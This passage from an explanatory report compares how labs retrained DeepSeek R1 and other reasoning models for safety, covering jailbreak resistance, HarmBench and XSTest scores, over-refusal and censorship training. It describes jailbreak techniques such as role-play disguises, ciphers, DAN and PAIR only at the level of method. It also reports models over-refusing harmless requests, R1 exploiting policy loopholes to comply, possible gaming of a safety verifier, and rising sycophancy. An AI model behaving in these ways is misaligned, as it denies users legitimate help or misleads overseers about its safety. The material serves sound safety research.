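R1 1776 gave harmful answers four percentage points more often than R1, but with 320 requests that gap could easily be chance. Perplexity's training therefore did not clearly weaken R1's refusals of harmful requests, even though R1 may have learned to refuse harmful and politically sensitive requests in the same stage. R1's refusal rate also had less room to fall than that of the Qwen model in Yong and Bach's experiment, which refused nearly all harmful requests before its reasoning training.

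The lower harmful rate for R1 1776's reasoning is probably an artifact of parsing errors. Microsoft recorded 67 of them for R1 1776 and 26 for R1, and the published rates can be reproduced only by counting those cases in the total but not as harmful. Without them, the rates are about 43% for R1 and 41% for R1 1776. Excluding them also widens the gap on final answers to nearly seven points, which could still be due to chance.

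More than half of MAI-DS-R1's improvement over R1 concerns copyright. The rates imply that R1 gave 141 harmful answers and MAI-DS-R1 gave 67. Of the 74 that disappeared, 39 were reproductions of protected text such as song lyrics. Without the copyright requests, the harmful share still fell substantially, from about 34% to 19%, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

The gain was also uneven. Harmful answers about illegal activities fell from 10 to 1, and those about chemical and biological threats fell from 15 to 6. Those about cybercrime fell only from 27 to 20, a drop that might be due to chance. Cybercrime requests often ask for working code, so R1's programming skill makes its failures there more useful to an attacker.

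Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that the company had been able to change R1 "to remove the harmful side effects", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*. If he meant MAI-DS-R1, "reduce" would have been more accurate, because that model still gave harmful answers to about one in five HarmBench requests.

Neither card reports a test with jailbreaks, R1's worst weakness in DeepSeek's own tests, and Microsoft lists vulnerability to adversarial prompts among the remaining risks. The cards also report no test of over-refusal. A model trained on 110,000 examples about declining requests might well refuse some harmless requests, and neither HarmBench nor the knowledge and coding tests would reveal this.

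When customers use the model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, separate harm classifiers also screen prompts and answers by default.

Microsoft has since moved away from building on other companies' models. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* describes the company's 2026 reasoning model as "built from scratch". According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, the company avoided synthetic data in pre-training and argues against distilling other developers' models. For MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft had relied on R1 for both the weights and about 460,000 training answers.

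### Huawei and Zhejiang University's DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 trained in the opposite political direction. Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before companies offer them to the public, according to Reuters' *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*. DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project. China Unicom also named its own fine-tuned R1 DeepSeek-R1-Safe, so the two models' results are sometimes easy to confuse.

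The project's published description, Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* (the last word means "framework"), sets out four steps:

1. The developers built a safety dataset in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". Each example has a safe reply and written reasoning about safety.
2. They used this data for supervised training.
3. They applied reinforcement learning, including RLHF.
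4. They tested both safety and general ability.

Huawei ran the training on 1,000 of its own Ascend chips. The developers published the weights, and their code repository has software for running the model but not the safety dataset. Other labs can therefore copy the model's behaviour but can't inspect or edit the safety examples used to train it.

Huawei's figures, as Reuters gives them, are much better for plain requests than for disguised ones.

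| Measure | Huawei's result |
|---|---|
| Defence against common harmful requests | Nearly 100% |
| Defence when role-play, invented scenarios or coded text disguise the request | 40% |
| Overall defence | 83% |
| Loss of general ability compared with R1 | Under 1% |

*Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the first figure covers 14 types of threat, including politically sensitive content, toxic speech and incitement to crime. Because the figure combines them, it can't show whether the model became better at refusing to help with weapons or mainly at avoiding politics. The article also says that the checks on general ability covered knowledge, mathematical reasoning and writing about hypothetical situations. They didn't include coding, the ability that suffered most when other teams added safety data to the distilled models.

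The overall figure of 83% depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If it is an average of the first two results, about 72% of the test prompts were undisguised. An even split between disguised and undisguised prompts would have given about 70%. Huawei also says its model beat R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-235B by 8% to 15% on the same test. That puts the original R1 between 68% and 77%, so it withstood at least two-thirds of the prompts before Huawei changed anything.

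At a 40% defence rate, most disguised requests still succeeded. Like DeepSeek before them, Huawei and Zhejiang University got much better results on openly harmful requests than on the same content in disguise. DeepSeek had relied partly on an external filter to enforce Chinese content rules, whereas Huawei and Zhejiang University trained such rules into the weights.

### What each developer counted as harm

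US and Chinese safety tests concentrate on different harms. The refusal questions in CHiSafetyBench, the Chinese benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used on the distilled models, are mostly about discrimination and violations of values, whereas many HarmBench requests are for practical help, such as writing malware. A model can often answer a prejudiced question harmlessly, but it can't easily do the same with a request for working malware. A low rate of harmful answers on the Chinese benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on HarmBench.

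US and Chinese developers agree on much of what their models should refuse. Rager and colleagues found that Llama 3.3, the distilled R1, the 8-bit R1 1776 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku all refused requests about hacking, human trafficking, weapons and self-harm. Llama and Claude answered questions about Chinese politics, but the distilled R1 refused.

Copyright is a less obvious disagreement. DeepSeek had played down R1's copyright failures on HarmBench, and this is where Microsoft's model improved most.

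These models all began as R1, so they share its pre-training and DeepSeek's recipe. The training that each developer added must therefore explain why MAI-DS-R1 answers political questions that DeepSeek-R1-Safe is trained to decline. Microsoft and Perplexity, in the United States, got R1's reasoning ability and existing refusals with its weights, but no written account of what DeepSeek considered unsafe. Microsoft took its harmful questions from Ai2 and set its own standard for the answers. Huawei and Zhejiang University worked from laws and official values, and Perplexity defined only what the model should stop refusing.

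The comparison can't show whose method works best. Microsoft tested three of the models on the same prompts, but DeepSeek-R1-Safe came out months later and Huawei used a different test. The companies also used different amounts of data, and only Huawei and Zhejiang University report adding reinforcement learning.

Very little data can change which questions a model declines. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's blocked answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. It then blocked 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its mathematics and science scores. It also blocked more questions on other Chinese political topics.

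## Ai2's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: a US recipe that publishes its safety data

The harmful questions that Microsoft used to retrain R1 came from Tülu 3, a recipe that Ai2 published in November 2024. A year later Ai2 released Olmo 3, which reuses most of those questions in a recipe that relies heavily on Chinese methods and models. Ai2 published the training data for every stage of both recipes, so outsiders can see where the safety examples appear and, in most cases, which model wrote the answers.

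### How Ai2 built the safety data

In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert and colleagues assembled 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 12% of them (110,983) concern safety and non-compliance, and these come from three collections that Ai2 and its academic partners had made earlier that year.

CoCoNot supplied 10,983 requests, including the incomplete and unanswerable ones that count as non-compliance.

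WildGuardMix, which was built to train the harm classifier WildGuard, supplied 50,000 prompts, both plain and adversarial. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that leaving out the machine-written adversarial examples lowered the classifier's score for spotting harm in disguised prompts from 85.5 to 77.1, while its score on plain prompts fell only from 91.7 to 90.7. A classifier is not a chat model, but the result fits R1's record of coping with plain harmful questions and failing on disguised ones.

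The other 50,000 came from WildJailbreak, which has 262,000 prompt-response pairs according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the dataset's makers collected jailbreak tactics from real users' chats and used them to disguise new requests. WildJailbreak has four parts: plain harmful prompts, plain harmless ones, disguised harmful ones, and harmless ones that look like jailbreaks. The harmless parts are there to prevent over-refusal. For example, a model should respond to a question about killing a frozen computer process even though it sounds violent, and to an elaborate role-play about a poker game even though it resembles a jailbreak.

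### Tülu 3 without its safety data

Lambert and colleagues also trained their 8-billion-parameter model without the safety data. After SFT, this version averaged 74.7 on six safety tests, compared with 93.1 for the version trained with the data. The two versions' scores for other skills differed by no more than about two points.

Two of the six tests also give credit for answering harmless prompts, so a score of 74.7 is worse than it sounds. XSTest, for example, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, so a model that never refused anything would score 56%. But two of the tests come from the same projects as the training data (WildGuard and WildJailbreak), so the drop may overstate how much the data helps against unfamiliar attacks.

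Safety scores were highest right after SFT. Over the later stages, the 8B model's score on harmful requests from HarmBench fell from 98.4 to 94.7, and its score on WildJailbreak's test set fell from 86.7 to 78.8. But XSTest rose from 90.4 to 93.3, so those stages may have removed some unnecessary refusals along with useful ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a similar decline in the smallest version of Ai2's next model, the 1B, whose safety average fell from 93.2 to 89.9 during direct preference optimization (DPO).

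### What Olmo 3 took from China

Ai2 announced Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and released an update, Olmo 3.1, in December. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters and fall into two main lines. Olmo 3 Think reasons before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

Chinese work appears in all three stages, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document. R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote much of the reasoning that Think learned to imitate. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote its preference pairs. The reinforcement-learning algorithm is a variant of DeepSeek's GRPO, with several changes from DAPO, a refinement that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025:

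- Ai2 discards any prompt for which all eight sampled answers get the same score, since GRPO learns nothing from a tie, and draws another prompt to fill the gap.
- GRPO's clipping rule usually stops rewarding an update once a token's probability has moved by 20% in either direction. Ai2 allows a rise of 27.2%, so a token with a 1% chance can reach 1.27% in one update instead of 1.2%.
- Every token in a batch carries the same weight, whereas the original method gives each answer the same weight and so discounts the tokens in long ones.
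- Ai2 dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Ai2 also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, a change it took from a paper on a variant called Dr GRPO. The advantage of answer i becomes simply

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

If seven of eight answers score 1.0 and the eighth scores 0.9, standard GRPO gives the seven an advantage of +0.38 each and the eighth −2.65. Ai2's version gives them +0.0125 and −0.0875, so the small difference in reward has little effect. This avoids the problem that R1's language scores could cause.

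The techniques Ai2 borrowed from DAPO came with mathematics problems, so Ai2 had no safety component to keep or drop. The changes could still affect refusals. Removing the drift penalty takes away one restraint on forgetting earlier training, although Ai2 found that this did not destabilize the model. If a lab added harmful prompts to this stage, any prompt the model always refused would be filtered out because all the responses to it would get the same score.

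### Who wrote the safety answers

The table shows the number of prompts from CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak in each stage of Olmo 3. The Think SFT figures are for the 32B model.

| Stage | Safety prompts | Share of stage | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | 86,224 | 3.8% | R1 |
| Think DPO | 11,881 | 5.9% | Qwen3 32B (preferred), Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) |
| Think reinforcement learning | None listed | – | Olmo itself |
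| Instruct SFT | 110,295 | 5.1% | Earlier Ai2 data, partly rewritten by GPT-4.1 |
| Instruct DPO | 26,671 | 10.3% | Qwen3 pairs, and pairs that GPT-4.1 picked from many models' answers |
| Instruct reinforcement learning | None listed | – | Olmo itself |

For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 kept Tülu 3's safety prompts and used R1 to generate new reasoning and answers, much as Microsoft had done. R1 was a risky choice because it was vulnerable to jailbreaks.

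Ai2 filtered R1's output, removing examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values" and any response in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese. Ettinger and colleagues' filtering statistics for the safety datasets include no check that the answers were safe. However, before those filters, WildGuardMix had already shrunk from about 50,000 prompts to 38,794, and WildJailbreak to 41,420, so Ai2 may have removed some unsafe answers earlier.

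The preference pairs are based on delta learning, the idea that the contrast between two answers matters more than the quality of the better one. Ai2 tested this on a development version of Think. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the model's average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, raised it to 72.9.

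This works when the larger model's answer is nearly always better, as in mathematics. When a request is harmful, the larger model may comply skilfully while the smaller one refuses or writes nonsense, and DPO would then train the model to comply. Ai2 does not describe checking which answer in a pair was safer.

Half of the main preference data for Instruct came from such Qwen3 pairs. For the other half, GPT-4.1 judged four answers to each prompt, and Ai2 kept the best and the worst.

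The reinforcement-learning data covers mathematics, coding, following instructions precisely and general chat. Qwen3 32B scored the chat answers, so a Chinese model also supplied part of the reward. The published judging prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and creativity, but not harm. The data may still include some safety prompts, because 7,129 of Think's chat prompts came from Tülu 3's SFT mix and Ai2 doesn't mention removing the safety portion. The judge compares the model's answer with a reference answer, which for a safety prompt would often be a refusal.

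### Scores on harm and over-refusal

Ettinger and colleagues tested the models after each stage. Higher scores are better throughout the table. "DAN" stands for Do Anything Now, a well-known family of jailbreaks. The two WildJailbreak columns cover disguised prompts. The average also includes three tests not shown in the table, one of which is XSTest.

| 32B model | HarmBench, safe | DAN, refused | WildJailbreak harmful, refused | WildJailbreak harmless, answered | Average of six tests |
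|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, after SFT | 66.5 | 16.7 | 17.6 | 99.2 | 64.8 |
| Think, after DPO | 69.7 | 15.6 | 17.5 | 99.6 | 65.3 |
| Think 3.0, finished | 73.5 | 20.2 | 25.6 | 99.7 | 68.8 |
| Think 3.1, longer training | 89.7 | 54.7 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 83.6 |
| Instruct 3.1, after SFT | 90.5 | 93.6 | 83.5 | 86.9 | 92.1 |
| Instruct 3.1, after DPO | 93.9 | 84.9 | 51.5 | 99.6 | 88.9 |
| Instruct 3.1, finished | 96.0 | 85.2 | 60.5 | 98.8 | 89.5 |
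| Qwen3, reasoning | 67.3 | 59.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 77.3 | 87.7 | 25.7 | 99.3 | 81.6 |

After SFT, Think had the same weakness as R1. It did tolerably on plain harmful requests but refused few disguised ones. Instruct started from Think's SFT model and was trained on largely the same safety prompts with different answers, and it refused most of the disguised requests.

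The 27-point gap between the two Olmo models could come from R1's answers or from reasoning itself. Qwen3 allows a rough estimate of reasoning's effect, because the same weights can run with or without it. Turning reasoning off raised Qwen3's average by nearly 13 points, about half the Olmo gap. R1's answers may explain some of the rest, though Instruct was also trained on more safety examples.

Training on R1's answers was still far better than training without safety data. OpenThinker3-7B, which was trained on much of the same mathematics, science and code data as Olmo but without the safety sets, averaged 31.6 on these tests. Olmo 3 Think 7B averaged 65.8 after SFT. The two have different base models, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

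DPO made Instruct less likely to refuse disguised prompts, including harmful ones. It answered 99.6% of the disguised harmless prompts, up from 86.9%, but refused only 51.5% of the disguised harmful ones, down from 83.5%. Qwen3 32B with reasoning off, which wrote many of the preferred answers, refuses only 25.7% of those harmful prompts, so Instruct may have learned to comply from Qwen's answers. The GPT-4.1 pairs could also have contributed, but Ai2 doesn't report safety scores separately for the two kinds of pair.

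The oddest result came from Think 3.1, for which Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same prompts. Refusals of disguised harmful prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, and the model also began to refuse some harmless prompts. In discussing the longer run, Ai2 described most benchmarks outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following as "largely unchanged" apart from a drop in chat quality, which overlooks a 15-point rise in the safety average.

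Leftover safety prompts in the chat data may explain the jump, since longer training would repeatedly reward the same refusals. Anyone can check by searching the published dataset for them. Whatever the cause, this run shows that reasoning-focused reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken refusals.

The average can also hide severe over-refusal. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter open model from the research group LLM360, averaged 88.5, higher than Think 3.1. But it answered only 5.7% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which resemble jailbreaks.

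These tests somewhat favor Olmo. The WildGuard classifier graded the answers, and both its training data and part of the test set come from the projects that supplied Olmo's safety prompts. Ai2 removed training examples that overlapped heavily with test prompts, but prompts made by the same process still resemble each other. On StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test that has its own classifier and that Ai2 did not use during development, Instruct scored 91.7 against 86.9 for Qwen3 without reasoning. That lead is much smaller than the one on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. Think 3.1 also improved on StrongREJECT, from 80.8 to 90.5.

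### What full publication changes

A lab that copies Ai2's whole recipe gets the safety data by default. Researchers have already reused the recipe for unrelated purposes. *WildTrace* (2026), which studies how to detect whether a model saw particular training data, retrained Olmo 3 models on the published Instruct sets for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran Ai2's post-training for OLMo 2 with the original scripts, and its DPO run took the same 2,905 steps as Ai2's. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which asks whether writing about AI in the pre-training data affects how models behave, used Olmo 3's SFT and DPO mix but skipped reinforcement learning. This left out no listed safety data because Ai2 put it in the first two stages, whereas skipping reinforcement learning in R1's recipe would remove the safety reward.

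Companies can also reuse the data more easily than Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, whose licence forbids commercial use. Ai2 filtered examples with non-commercial or unclear licences out of Olmo 3's SFT data.

Leaving the safety data out is just as easy, since it consists of three named datasets, about 5% of Instruct's SFT mix, that can be removed with a few lines of code. Ai2's experiments give developers who copy the recipe only weak reasons to keep it. When Ai2 removed the safety prompts from a trial DPO mix, the average score on nine ability tests fell from 54.3 to 51.0, mostly because of lower coding and chat scores. Removing other categories had equally erratic effects, so the drop may have little to do with safety. Ai2 also publishes Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which has no listed safety data and skips SFT as R1-Zero did. Ai2's tables of safety results don't include it.

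Publication also lets outsiders trace faults to their source. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B goes along with users for the sake of agreeing. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high afterwards. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone raised it more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. Nobody outside DeepSeek could run that comparison on R1. The finding also means a developer who keeps all three safety datasets can still introduce unwanted behaviour through data with no safety label.

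Ai2 intends to keep publishing this way. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes the training software behind the next generation of Olmo and Ai2's commitment to keep openly releasing the tools behind each new model.

Chinese developers can download the same files as anyone else. The clearest commercial reuse is by a US company, Microsoft, in MAI-DS-R1. The research projects above don't show whether any Chinese company has trained a released model on Ai2's safety data, and a company that had might not disclose it.

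## Deliberative alignment and Chinese safety training for reasoning models

Ai2 published its safety prompts, answers and training code together. OpenAI published far less about deliberative alignment, its method for making reasoning models safe. In December 2024, it explained how the method worked but did not release the data. By April 2025, research groups in China and the US had each rebuilt parts of the method, using DeepSeek's R1 to write the training examples.

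### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that ordinary safety training has two faults. A chat model has to answer difficult requests without time to think, and it never sees the rules it is supposed to follow. In RLHF and Constitutional AI, the rules only determine which answers get good labels, so the model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI instead teaches a reasoning model the text of the rules and trains it to think about them before answering.

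The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives the model a safety-related prompt along with the written policy for that type of request. The model reasons about the policy and answers. A judge model that can also read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
3. It deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text.
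4. In reinforcement learning, the same judge, still with access to the policy, supplies the reward.

The deletion in the third step forces the model to learn the policy. Call the user's prompt x, the policy s, the reasoning c and the answer y. OpenAI samples c and y from π(c, y | x, s), the model's distribution when it can see the policy, but the fine-tuning minimizes

L = −log π(c, y | x)

where the policy is missing. The reasoning still refers to the policy, so the model can make that reasoning likely only by remembering what the policy contains.

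OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who asks o1, in a simple cipher, how to take payments for a pornographic site without being traced by the police. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, identifies the cipher as an attempt to get around its rules and recalls the policy on helping people break the law. It then refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o and other leading models at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions. That comparison can't separate the effect of deliberative alignment from the effect of o1's stronger reasoning. DeepSeek's tests offer some outside evidence. In them, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than any model except DeepSeek's filtered ones, but it also refused half of the direct questions.

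To copy deliberative alignment, a lab would need written policies, prompts sorted by type of harm, a judge model and a reasoning model to start from. OpenAI explains what each is for in its announcement but provides none of them there. R1's open weights provided a capable reasoning model from January 2025, but a lab still had to write the policies and find the prompts.

### RealSafe-R1: the reasoning without the policies

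In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the safety of five of the models distilled from R1, which often complied with harmful requests. The team came from Tsinghua University, two other Chinese universities and the company RealAI, and is different from the Zhang and colleagues team at China Unicom. They cite deliberative alignment as an inspiration and credit DeepSeek with the idea of training small models on R1's reasoning.

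They noticed that R1 often mentioned a risk in its reasoning and then helped anyway. When asked how to hold a large event without the police finding out, it noted that the methods might be illegal but then recommended encrypted messaging apps. R1 could evidently recognize danger but had no clear instruction about what to do next.

Zhang and colleagues tried OpenAI's approach and showed R1 a policy for each type of harm, but R1 sometimes found loopholes by classifying a harmful request under a category with looser rules. They therefore replaced the policies with one general instruction to look for illegal or unethical risks while thinking, refuse clearly if a risk was obvious, and otherwise do as the user asked.

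The harmful prompts came from Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF and the jailbreak collection JailbreakV-28k. The team kept only explicit refusals, which left 10,000 examples for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. They fine-tuned each model for one pass through this set, which takes fewer than 120 updates at their batch size, and did no reinforcement learning.

The table shows each model before and after safety training. StrongREJECT scores the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. Here it scores answers given under PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target model's answers. The last column averages scores on four tests of mathematics, science and coding.

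| Model size | Harm score under PAIR | Harmful XSTest prompts fully refused | Harmless XSTest prompts fully answered | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.48 → 0.02 | 35.5% → 85.5% | 78.4% → 18.4% | 40.8 → 38.8 |
| 7B | 0.61 → 0.11 | 35.5% → 98.0% | 90.0% → 9.6% | 59.5 → 58.5 |
| 8B | 0.71 → 0.25 | 24.5% → 87.0% | 90.8% → 56.8% | 55.4 → 54.6 |
| 14B | 0.72 → 0.15 | 24.5% → 87.0% | 94.0% → 74.8% | 68.0 → 69.1 |
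| 32B | 0.73 → 0.27 | 26.5% → 81.0% | 94.0% → 79.2% | 71.0 → 69.9 |

The models kept almost all of their reasoning ability, although coding scores fell slightly at every size. Zhang and colleagues report that four of the five models had a higher average score after training, but this average includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and all five improved on that test.

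The safety training also caused over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues call it a "slight increase", which is badly wrong for the smaller models. The 7B model fully answered fewer than one in ten harmless prompts, so it had largely learned to refuse anything that sounded dangerous. Even the 32B model refused to say how best to "execute a risky plan". The team suggests this is likely because every example in the training set ended in a refusal.

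### STAR-1: policies rebuilt from public rules

STAR-1, the dataset that Yong and Bach used to repair s1.1, keeps more of OpenAI's design. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), who were at UC Santa Cruz, Google and a US national laboratory, first circulated *STAR-1* in April 2025. They point out that earlier work had provided no concrete policies or datasets, and set out to supply both.

They wrote eight policies, one for each category of harm, drawing on the public usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and a list of rules for how to respond. The team collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources, including Peking University's BeaverTails, and removed near-duplicates to leave 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into the categories, and R1 was given the relevant policy for each request and wrote reasoning and an answer.

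GPT-4o then gave each example separate scores out of ten for safety, for using only the relevant rules, and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples, under 6%, got full marks on all three. The team trimmed these to 1,000 by removing examples from over-represented sources and categories.

This filter may explain why policies worked here when they had failed for RealSafe-R1. If R1 produced reasoning that evaded a policy, the example would probably have scored lower and been filtered out.

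| R1-distilled model | Safety average | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 → 90.3 | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| 7B | 45.4 → 93.3 | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| 8B | 55.7 → 94.6 | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| 14B | 64.5 → 95.6 | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| 32B | 68.4 → 96.1 | 74.8 → 76.1 |

The 40% average safety gain is in percentage points. Average scores rose from about 54 to 94 on four tests that Llama Guard graded, while reasoning scores fell by an average of 1.1 points. All five models were also safer on these tests than Alibaba's or Meta's own assistants of the same size, which scored between 80.7 and 88.0. Training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight chips.

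Wang and colleagues credit both the policies and the strict filter. Using the 1.5B and 7B models, they compared STAR-1 with *SafeChain*'s data, which contains reasoning about safety but doesn't cite policies. A random 1,000 SafeChain examples gave an average safety score of 66.6, while 1,000 STAR-1 examples with middling marks gave 80.0 and the 1,000 with the highest marks gave 91.8. The gap between the two STAR-1 sets is good evidence for the filter, but the gap between SafeChain and the middling STAR-1 examples is weaker evidence for the policies, because the two datasets also have different prompts.

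When the reasoning was removed from STAR-1, leaving only the answers, the average safety score fell by 36 points for the 1.5B model but by only 5 for the 8B model. So reasoning about safety clearly helps small reasoning models, but the experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning has to refer to a written policy. Ordinary chat models did better with the answers alone, so OpenAI's approach may suit only models that already reason.

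The two STAR-1 models tested also refused too much, answering only 68.9% of harmless XSTest prompts on average. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones and had R1 answer them. Adding 915 of these examples to the training data raised the figure to 78.1% but lowered the safety average from 94.0 to 90.3.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) attributes this kind of failure partly to the rules themselves. For example, an instructor might host a simple website for students to attack as a class exercise. A model that has learned a rule against generating cyberattacks would probably refuse to help, although the exercise is harmless. In the RealSafe-R1 experiment, the model had the opposite problem, using loopholes in the wording of the rules to justify complying.

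### SafeWork-R1: several judges and more reinforcement learning

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, relied much more on reinforcement learning. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes how it trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that takes images as well as text, using a four-stage framework called SafeLadder:

1. SFT teaches the model to reason at length, using examples that include some distilled from R1.
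2. Reinforcement learning improves general ability, then trains safety, human values and general ability together.
3. More reinforcement learning encourages shorter reasoning, with GRPO used for the safety and value prompts.
4. A last round teaches the model to search the web and to report confidence that matches its accuracy.

The lab trained the model for general ability before safety because it had found that models tend to forget safety training when they later learn harder tasks.

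Three judge models, which the lab calls verifiers, supply many of the rewards. The safety verifier is a small Qwen model trained on about 45,000 image-and-text examples and other data, including samples from Ai2's WildGuard and 20,000 harmless queries with both helpful answers and refusals. Its labels include "unnecessary refusal", so it can flag excess caution as well as harm. The value verifier, trained with GRPO on 80,000 examples, outputs a verdict of good or bad. The knowledge verifier was trained to give lower scores to correct answers that the model had only guessed.

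The headline safety gain of 46.54% appears to be a relative increase, so it is not comparable with STAR-1's 40%, which is in percentage points. On the lab's five main safety and value tests, the average rose from about 52 to 77, a gain of 25 points, or 48%. STAR-1's relative gain would be 74%. The tests and starting models also differed, so neither figure shows which recipe is better.

SafeWork-R1's average on five general tests rose from 61.2 to 68.9. This gain can't be attributed to safety training, since the model was also trained on reasoning and general tasks. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 86.3 to 74.9. The lab describes this as "no significant drop", but a loss of 11 points is substantial.

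The lab also applied the second and third stages to R1-70B, which DeepSeek had made by distilling R1 into Llama. This is a better test of the safety stages because R1-70B could already reason.

| Test | R1-70B | After SafeLadder |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful (lower is better) | 21.8% | 0.5% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful (lower is better) | 62.0% | 0.2% |
| FLAMES, harmless answers to adversarial Chinese prompts | 31.6% | 72.2% |
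| XSTest, harmless prompts not refused | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 67.1% | 74.2% |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 59.1% | 58.1% |

Unlike RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1, SafeLadder made the model much safer without increasing over-refusal. Two likely reasons are that the safety verifier's training data included harmless queries and that the model received a separate reward for helpfulness.

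The jailbreak results deserve less confidence. SafeWork-R1 gave harmless responses to 95.4% of single-message attacks and 90.2% of attacks spread over a conversation, up from 79.4% and 60.6% for the original Qwen model. But the lab scored the responses with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training, so the model may have learned to produce harmful responses that the verifier misses. When staff read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the verifier had scored as mild.

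The third stage is consistent with an earlier finding that R1's distilled models became safer when they couldn't reason. In an experiment with shorter reasoning, the lab's model gave harmless responses 83.6% of the time, compared with 81.1% without that training.

### What each recipe took from OpenAI

| | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits deliberative alignment | Yes, as an inspiration | Yes, as a guiding principle | No |
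| Written policies in the teacher's prompt | Tried and dropped | Eight, newly written | None described |
| Selection of safety examples for SFT | Kept explicit refusals | GPT-4o, checking against the policies | No separate safety set described |
| Reinforcement learning with a safety judge | No | No | Yes |

RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 are documented cases of borrowing from deliberative alignment. Both had a reasoning model produce safety reasoning under instructions, then trained on the result. Neither copied the reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues say they wanted to avoid the cost of OpenAI's full procedure.

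SafeWork-R1 looks closer to OpenAI's method in one respect, because a judge rewards safe answers during reinforcement learning. But *SafeWork-R1* doesn't cite the deliberative alignment paper among its 86 references. It cites OpenAI's report on o1, but as an example of progress in reasoning. The lab also uses the word "deliberative" for web searching, so the shared word isn't evidence of borrowing.

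The web-search stage also has a multiplier that rises when the model's reliability is too low, much as the penalty for harm rises in Peking University's Safe RLHF. The lab cites a 2022 paper on constrained reinforcement learning, rather than Safe RLHF, for this multiplier. Two groups can arrive at similar designs from the same older mathematics, so the similarity alone doesn't show that one copied the other.

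### GRPO as a safety method

Most copies of R1's recipe used GRPO only for tasks with checkable answers. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses GRPO to teach models when to refuse. The paper comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and universities in China and Singapore, and credits GRPO to *DeepSeekMath*.

ReSI is an automated loop that uses three attack methods to find weaknesses in a model, starting from requests in Ai2's WildJailbreak. It then tries several kinds of training on the successful attacks, with GPT-4o proposing and revising the recipes. It accepts a new version only if safety improves and neither helpfulness nor instruction-following drops by more than a set amount. The loop then attacks the new version, and it stops when no candidate passes. DeepSeek's model went through three accepted rounds, while Qwen and Ministral went through two.

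When SFT produces an acceptable version, ReSI continues training it with GRPO. The reward, which comes from an earlier method called AlphaAlign, is

R(x, y) = S(x, y) if the request is harmful

R(x, y) = S(x, y) × C(x, y) if the request is harmless

S is 1 for a safe answer and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the model fully does what the user asked and 0 if it refuses any part. The harmless requests resemble the attacks on the surface, so the model can't score well by reacting to suspicious wording.

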